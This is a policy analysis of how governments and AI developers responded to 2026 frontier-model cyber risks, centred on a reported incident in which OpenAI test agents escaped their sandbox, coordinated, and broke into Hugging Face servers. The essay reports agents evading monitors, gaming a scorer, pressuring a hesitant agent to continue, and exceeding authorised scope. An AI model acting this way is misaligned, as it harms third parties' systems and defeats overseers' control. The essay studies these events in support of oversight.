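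Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the meeting at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). This was easier because many of the bankers were already in Washington, as White House adviser Kevin Hassett noted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had political reasons to dismiss a warning that made Anthropic look important, but they passed it on to the banks.

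Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision. If Hassett is right, the government was involved in the restriction from the start, but Anthropic's announcement does not confirm this.

The British response shows most clearly how the two kinds of warning worked together. In *AI cyber threats*, their letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed. She also cited the trend, which Computer Weekly reports as a doubling every four months, down from eight. Her department had produced the eight-month estimate about five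 months before the letter and the four-month estimate about two months before it, while the demonstration came just eight days before. The model prompted the ministers to write, and the trend helped them explain why the danger would grow.

AISI could test Mythos Preview quickly because it had already built the simulations. Ministers therefore had a finding from their own testers and did not have to rely on a company's claims about its product. Earlier work tracking the trend made the response faster and better informed, much as Davis expected strategic warning to do.

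British regulators backed the advice. In *Letter to operators of an essential service*, Natalie Black of the telecoms regulator Ofcom wrote that she expected operators to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance and that Ofcom would contact them to check their progress. The joint statement of 15 May, published by the FCA, warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security faced growing danger. It created no new requirements, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) reads it as a clear signal of how supervisors will apply the existing rules.

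Officials also began sharing what they knew across borders. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The European Commission took nearly eight weeks to confirm its own access to the model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) dates that confirmation to the day before the US order. The EU had the strictest law on such models but could not yet enforce it against their developers.

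### The executive order and the export controls

Trump had planned to sign the executive order on 21 May, Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026) reports. He scrapped that version after industry objections, according to CIO Dive, and signed another 12 days later. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so officials had probably started by late April.

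The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts its firmest duties on the government. The cybersecurity agency CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing flaws. Officials also had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

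That threshold depends on what a model can do, which addresses one of the main complaints about compute thresholds. But developers take part voluntarily, and because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether anyone has changed it.

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials could act quickly because they used existing export law and applied it to a single company.

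Anthropic had released two models three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality. It says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. It also says that much weaker models could produce the same results. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

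This was the only binding limit that any government placed on a developer in the events that began on 7 April. A specific report about one product triggered it, two months after the demonstration and much longer after the trend appeared. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, the case also shows that officials who act on a specific sign may react strongly to one model and leave alone others with the ability that worried them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, and the Commerce Department has not published its own assessment.

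### Amodei on what changed

In June, after the executive order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay whose explanation of these events largely matches this comparison. He recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do more than leave AI alone while they looked only at what it could do at the time. He writes that in the past few months the evidence of AI's power and risks "has become undeniable", and that Mythos Preview is perhaps the most emblematic example.

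He also concedes that there was a reason to wait in 2023 and 2024. It was unclear then which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025, for much the same reasons that Casper and colleagues give for process rules. He now wants mandatory tests of the largest models by qualified outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to how aviation regulators treat aircraft.

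Amodei is an interested party. His company, Anthropic, built the model, chose how to announce it and sells access to it, so a claim that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" is also an advertisement. Expensive tests might burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. For years he had wanted governments to do more, and he would naturally see the latest evidence as proof that he had been right.

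Some of his testimony deserves more weight than that suggests. A government with the power to block dangerous models could block his, and the Commerce Department did something similar to Anthropic that same month. He was also in many of the conversations he describes. His account of the timing matches the public dates, especially in the United States, where the White House went from a framework for overriding state laws in March to an order on testing models in June.

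"Undeniable" is still too strong. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and people who had studied the model disagreed about how much had changed. Amodei also suggests that biological risks may soon follow. The cyber results make that more plausible because they show a model combining separate skills in a long task. But laboratory work happens outside a computer, so these results are limited evidence about biological risks.

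### Whether the model was close to the trend

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests and that its launch had not caused a disaster. GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's company network test in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The lead maintainer of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, said he saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

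Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests these objections against about 15 sets of public results and distinguishes discovering a flaw from building something that exploits it. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

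Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

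The sceptics were therefore partly right, but they were wrong about the part of the claim that matters most to an attacker. The absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI had safeguards, defenders were fixing flaws, and little time had passed.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which had pointed to much the same ability by about November 2026. Someone who believed the trend in 2025 should have been surprised only by how early the ability arrived. If a government had started a one-year programme of repairs when AISI made its estimate in November 2025, it would have expected to finish just in time. It would have been less than half finished when Mythos Preview appeared in April, but still far better off than if it had started then. In May, AISI could not tell whether the recent models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster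 trend. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still citing AISI's doubling times late in the year.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model probably added to the model's effect. Withholding a product costs money, so officials could learn more from the decision than from another chart. The cost is hard to measure, because free credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and the price it set for later use, $125 per million tokens of output, suggests that the model was expensive to run and hard to offer widely. Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent. It said it aimed to release models of this class at scale once it had better safeguards, and 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview it released Fable 5. It invited about 150 more organisations into its programme, according to Engadget's *Anthropic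 expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and on 6 October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was holding back Mythos Preview because of abilities it had observed in the model, and did not cite a threshold. OpenAI had set one in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

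On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the coming days.

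Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to give more people access to the full abilities later.

The Critical threshold is the most obvious reason OpenAI limited Astra's cyber features and paused some internal work, but it did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI first rated a model High in February, rated Astra Critical about seven months later, and began selling it two days after that. For most customers, the Critical rating, the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy, determined which questions Astra would refuse.

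OpenAI can reasonably reply that this is what a threshold is for. If the safeguards reliably keep ordinary users from the dangerous abilities, withholding the whole model from everyone would sacrifice a great deal and protect few people. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met its own standard. The pause it described in August covered only some of the work on Astra, whereas the 2025 text called for a broader halt unless the company had already specified its Critical safeguards. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so an outsider comparing the release with the original promise has to establish which version applied.

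OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the company would probably have been more careful with Astra in August even without a Critical level in its policy. The plan to sell one version widely and reserve another for vetted users depends on the safeguards working. In June, the Commerce Department got involved over a reported bypass just three days after Fable 5 was released.

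## The Hugging Face break-in: what developers and governments did after it

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, whereas AISI had chosen the target for Mythos Preview's simulated attacks. The break-in is the strongest specific warning sign so far that AI agents can act outside their developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training afterwards. Governments opened inquiries, agreed a voluntary accord and went to court, but by early December the US Congress had passed no law in response.

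### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The company had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work offline and separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

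Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that were impossible as set. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

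Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face believes they were looking for reference solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. The scorer did not check this, so the attack, on which hundreds of agents spent days, could not have raised their scores.

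Some of the agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. The company reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

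METR's account is the best independent evidence, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information, though METR states that nothing important was removed without a note in the text. There was so much material that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

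### What OpenAI had already seen

Smaller warning signs had appeared over the previous two months. In May, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

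On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The agents had regained internet access by 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July.

The leaders in charge of the July response did not understand that agents were talking to one another, although colleagues had seen this in May. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

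How long OpenAI took to respond therefore depends on the starting date. The company stopped the test on 20 July, one day after the alert that led it to discover the break-in, 23 days after staff had decided to let the test continue, and about 55 days after a team had first seen the behaviour. Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

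Each team saw a fault it could repair, and nobody had the job of asking whether the faults had a common cause. People inside a company can miss a specific warning sign this way. General forecasts of rising cyber ability did not help anyone notice the sign, although they might have led managers to assign somebody to look for a common cause.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI first stopped work connected with the break-in. It ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and soon paused use of its leading models on research computers wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It also locked away that model's weights.

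In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had then made a broader pause, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI's agents had learned some of their bad habits at this stage.

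Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and still held back some smaller experimental runs.

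OpenAI said it slowed down in August partly because of the break-in and partly because early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that Astra would be delayed. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI stresses, but on 19 July agents running another unreleased model from the same family used what earlier agents had left behind to regain control of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

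On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported, paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it did not announce this until 23 October, so for about three weeks most people outside the company would have assumed the pause was still in force. Rivals have little reason to join a pause that outsiders can't observe.

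Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its repaired systems. The agents still found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed those faults and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's move towards training its models in offline environments.

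Outsiders have not confirmed all of the repairs. METR and Redwood disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified this.

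On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This went further than the biology safeguards of 2025, which had not kept any model off the market. OpenAI acted on a test result, before the model had harmed anyone. However, no outside body made the decision, so OpenAI can reverse it alone.

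### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. It had reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, four of them affecting the same organisation. The model had been told it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had given it access.

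Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that carried out 100,000 similar runs could expect about four such intrusions. A failure that is very unlikely in any one run can therefore be likely across a large testing programme. The rate is only a rough guide because it depends on how many of the runs had a faulty environment.

In early August AISI reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

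Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own cyber tests. Reuters reported that both had resumed under new safeguards by 31 August. The company had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic used the announcement to repeat its call for a slower pace across the industry.

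Some of the changes Anthropic announced in August had begun earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work among them. But Gizmodo noted that the transfer had started in early April, around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so the July incidents can't have caused it.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What resumed |
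|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of the research model that led the break-in | From 25 July at the latest | OpenAI locked the weights away |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training, with more monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run, under new security rules |
| OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use, with internet access blocked |
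| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The company dropped the October date |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Tests, with new rules for the testers |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber tests | Briefly | Tests, with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Training |

The companies imposed all of these constraints on themselves. OpenAI's two general pauses were short, lasting 25 days in total. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in 25 days, so even a complete halt of that length would have delayed progress only slightly. The lasting measures are a larger burden. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

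Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The problem predated the July break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR used the attention to ask companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

### A fault to repair or a sign of worse to come

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and for the world, but many of its repairs were what an engineer would do about a badly configured test. Those repairs are enough if the cause was a configuration error, but a tendency in the models would show up again in the next test that has a flaw.

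A simple model shows how the two explanations fit together. The number of escapes to expect is

E = N × g × u

where N is the number of test or training runs, g is the share of runs with a gap that the agent is able to find, and u is the chance that the agent uses a gap once it has found one. Suppose a company carries out 100,000 runs, one in 1,000 has such a gap, and agents use half the gaps they find. It should expect 50 escapes. Closing nine in ten of the gaps cuts the number to five. Leaving the gaps open but training the agents to use only one in 50 cuts it to two.

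Repairs lower g and better training lowers u. But more capable agents find gaps that weaker ones would have missed, which raises g again. So the trend in capability still matters after a company has fixed everything an incident revealed.

Good evidence supports the configuration explanation. An error at an outside partner led to Anthropic's three incidents, and another error preceded OpenAI's escape in September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards and were working on impossible tasks. OpenAI ran tests afterwards and believes the safeguards it gives customers would have prevented the attack. These incidents don't suggest that ordinary users' chatbots are likely to hack anyone.

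The evidence about the models' own behaviour is stronger, though. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and increasingly sent one another unauthorised messages. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour. In AISI's test, nobody had opened internet access by mistake. Anthropic blamed its July incidents both on a failure of operational security and on two faults in its models, which it described as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

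OpenAI also measured u in a simulation. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its customer safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If this carries over to other situations, it is progress. But OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about, and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported trouble staying within its scope suggests the improvement may not last from one model to the next.

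The developers acted on both explanations. They fixed specific security holes and also changed how they train and monitor models, which a configuration error alone would not have required. In that limited sense the incidents worked as a warning shot, but they did not persuade either company to stop building more capable models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

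His argument is reasonable, since attackers will eventually have models as capable as these. It is also hard to disprove, because each new dangerous ability becomes a reason to build the next defensive model. The September escape came less than two weeks after Willison quoted him.

### What Washington did

Congress responded slowly. On 3 September, 44 days after OpenAI admitted its part, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, unveiled a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). By 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators from both parties separately demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question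 OpenAI*, 2026).

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage their systems cause, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

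The hearing was an acknowledgement. The inquiries count as preparation if they get OpenAI to produce records that officials lacked. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would be a constraint only if Congress passed it.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the break-in could at most have changed what the agency was looking for.

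President Trump opposed new limits. Axios reported that shortly after Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Trump rejected AI guardrails and said the only one the country needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", citing mainly competition with China. His response counts as an acknowledgement of the warning because he considered the case for restraint and rejected it.

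On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord is mostly preparation. An outside auditor could be valuable because much of what the public knows about the July incident depends on what OpenAI chose to share. But an auditor can only reveal problems, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that ignores them. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which at least makes one official responsible for the subject.

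Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. The two governments expected a further exchange by November. The channel is also a form of preparation, because if agents running in one country attacked systems in the other, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. The summit was happening anyway, so the incidents probably affected its agenda more than its timing.

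If China would gain from an American pause, as Trump argues, the best answer is an agreement that covers both countries, and the dialogue is a first step towards one. His argument is much weaker against rules that don't slow anyone down. A duty to log and report escapes would have taken OpenAI very little time compared with the weeks it spent on repairs.

### California, Europe and Australia

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. The complaint cites incidents involving Wikipedia's parent foundation and Australian government websites, among others. Not every loss of control was a successful attack, and no court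 has yet tested the claims.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. A month before the escape, OpenAI had told its staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the allegation is correct, the new procedure failed.

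The penalties Bonta wants are small for a company of OpenAI's size. He is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though it might count them differently. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power just to investigate the break-in. The injunction Bonta also seeks matters more than the penalties, because it could turn OpenAI's voluntary safeguards into legal requirements.

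A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed its own suit in California on 29 September. The group is asking only for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Bonta relied on old, general laws rather than SB 53. That law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to tamper with their own records might qualify, though lawyers could dispute this. The legislature wrote the definition for disasters, so it fits near misses badly, even though they provide early warning.

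Two other California bills concern independent checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Both are preparatory measures from February 2025, so the break-in did not prompt them, though it could strengthen the case for them.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can demand information from developers and fine them for misleading answers, so its requests for information carry more force than a senator's letter, though they are still preparation. The duties may not cover the model that led the attack, because they apply to models that a company puts on the European market and OpenAI never meant to release that one. The Commission has clearer grounds for investigating GPT-5.6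 Sol, which also took part.

In Australia, a hearing took up a breach of the portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. That is an acknowledgement for now.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Days after 21 July | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Two members of the US House | Unveiled a bill on AI agents | 44 | Proposed constraint |
| By 10 September | Senator Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI | 51 | Preparation |
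| 25 September | United States and China | Announced an incident channel and a dialogue | 66 | Preparation |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord | 70 | Preparation |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee | Held a hearing | 71 | Acknowledgement |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | 118 | Attempted constraint |

Measured this way, the companies responded much faster than governments. OpenAI stopped the test within a day of the decisive alert, and Anthropic searched its records and reported the results within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. But the comparison favors OpenAI, which had the evidence first and could act without a vote. Counting from the first sighting in May, OpenAI took longer to stop its agents than Congress took to produce a bill.

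Governments also had to wait for facts, which explains some of the delay in Washington. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting its role, on the same day that METR published its own, and the House bill followed eight days later.

### Why Congress passed no law

The simplest explanation for the lack of a federal law by early December is that fewer than five months had passed since the break-in. California took nearly 23 months to get from SB 1047 to a law in force. It is too early to say whether the break-in will lead to a federal law.

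The US government can act quickly when it already has the legal powers, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. After the July break-in, officials had no comparable power. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that existing laws may offer some routes to accountability. Lawyers will need time to find out which ones work.

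The damage was also modest, so the public had little to be angry about, even if the incident was vivid to people who study AI. Nobody died, few customers lost anything, and the victim's chief executive publicly excused the company responsible. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief, but few people needed relief after the break-in.

The companies' own response may also have eased the pressure for binding rules. By the time of the Senate hearing, OpenAI had published its report, paused training twice and signed the accord. These voluntary steps were better than nothing, but they gave senators who wanted to wait a reason to put off legislation.

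The president's opposition probably mattered more than any of these. Congress can rarely pass a law over a president's objection, and his own party controlled both chambers. Hawley's example shows that party alone did not determine members' views. His liability proposal also avoids part of the argument about China, since it would make careless companies pay without requiring anyone to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found that a warning event could slow a race only if payoffs changed in this kind of way.

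The outlook changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. They take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't separate fear of rogue agents from anger about data centres, so it can't show how much the break-in contributed.

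More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus. Its plans include quickly assessing the causes of AI incidents and advising Congress on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trump could veto the bill.

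## Forecasts that AI will build AI: Anthropic's delay and the British government's warning

No AI system has yet built its own successor without people directing the work, so anyone who holds back for fear of recursive self-improvement is acting mainly on a forecast. OpenAI warned in 2023, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recalls, that a model able to improve itself could set off progress too fast for anyone to react to. The EU's AI Act also mentions the danger. In 2026 developers began to publish measurements of how much AI already contributes to their research. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run, and the British prime minister had promised to make control of AI the main goal of his country's year leading the G20.

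### Who measured what

In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work. The first figures came in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which stated that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, under human supervision. OpenAI gave its own figures to AISI, the British testing institute, and METR studied Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October.

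| Measure | Result | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 level | Anthropic | More code need not mean more progress |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Agents' work per researcher per day | From about half a working day early in the year to nearly six | OpenAI | Counts effort, not results |
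| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times higher with AI | Anthropic employees, in informal polls | Quick guesses about individual work |
| Growth in test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

The 12-fold and 1.9-fold figures could both be right. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a new model 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

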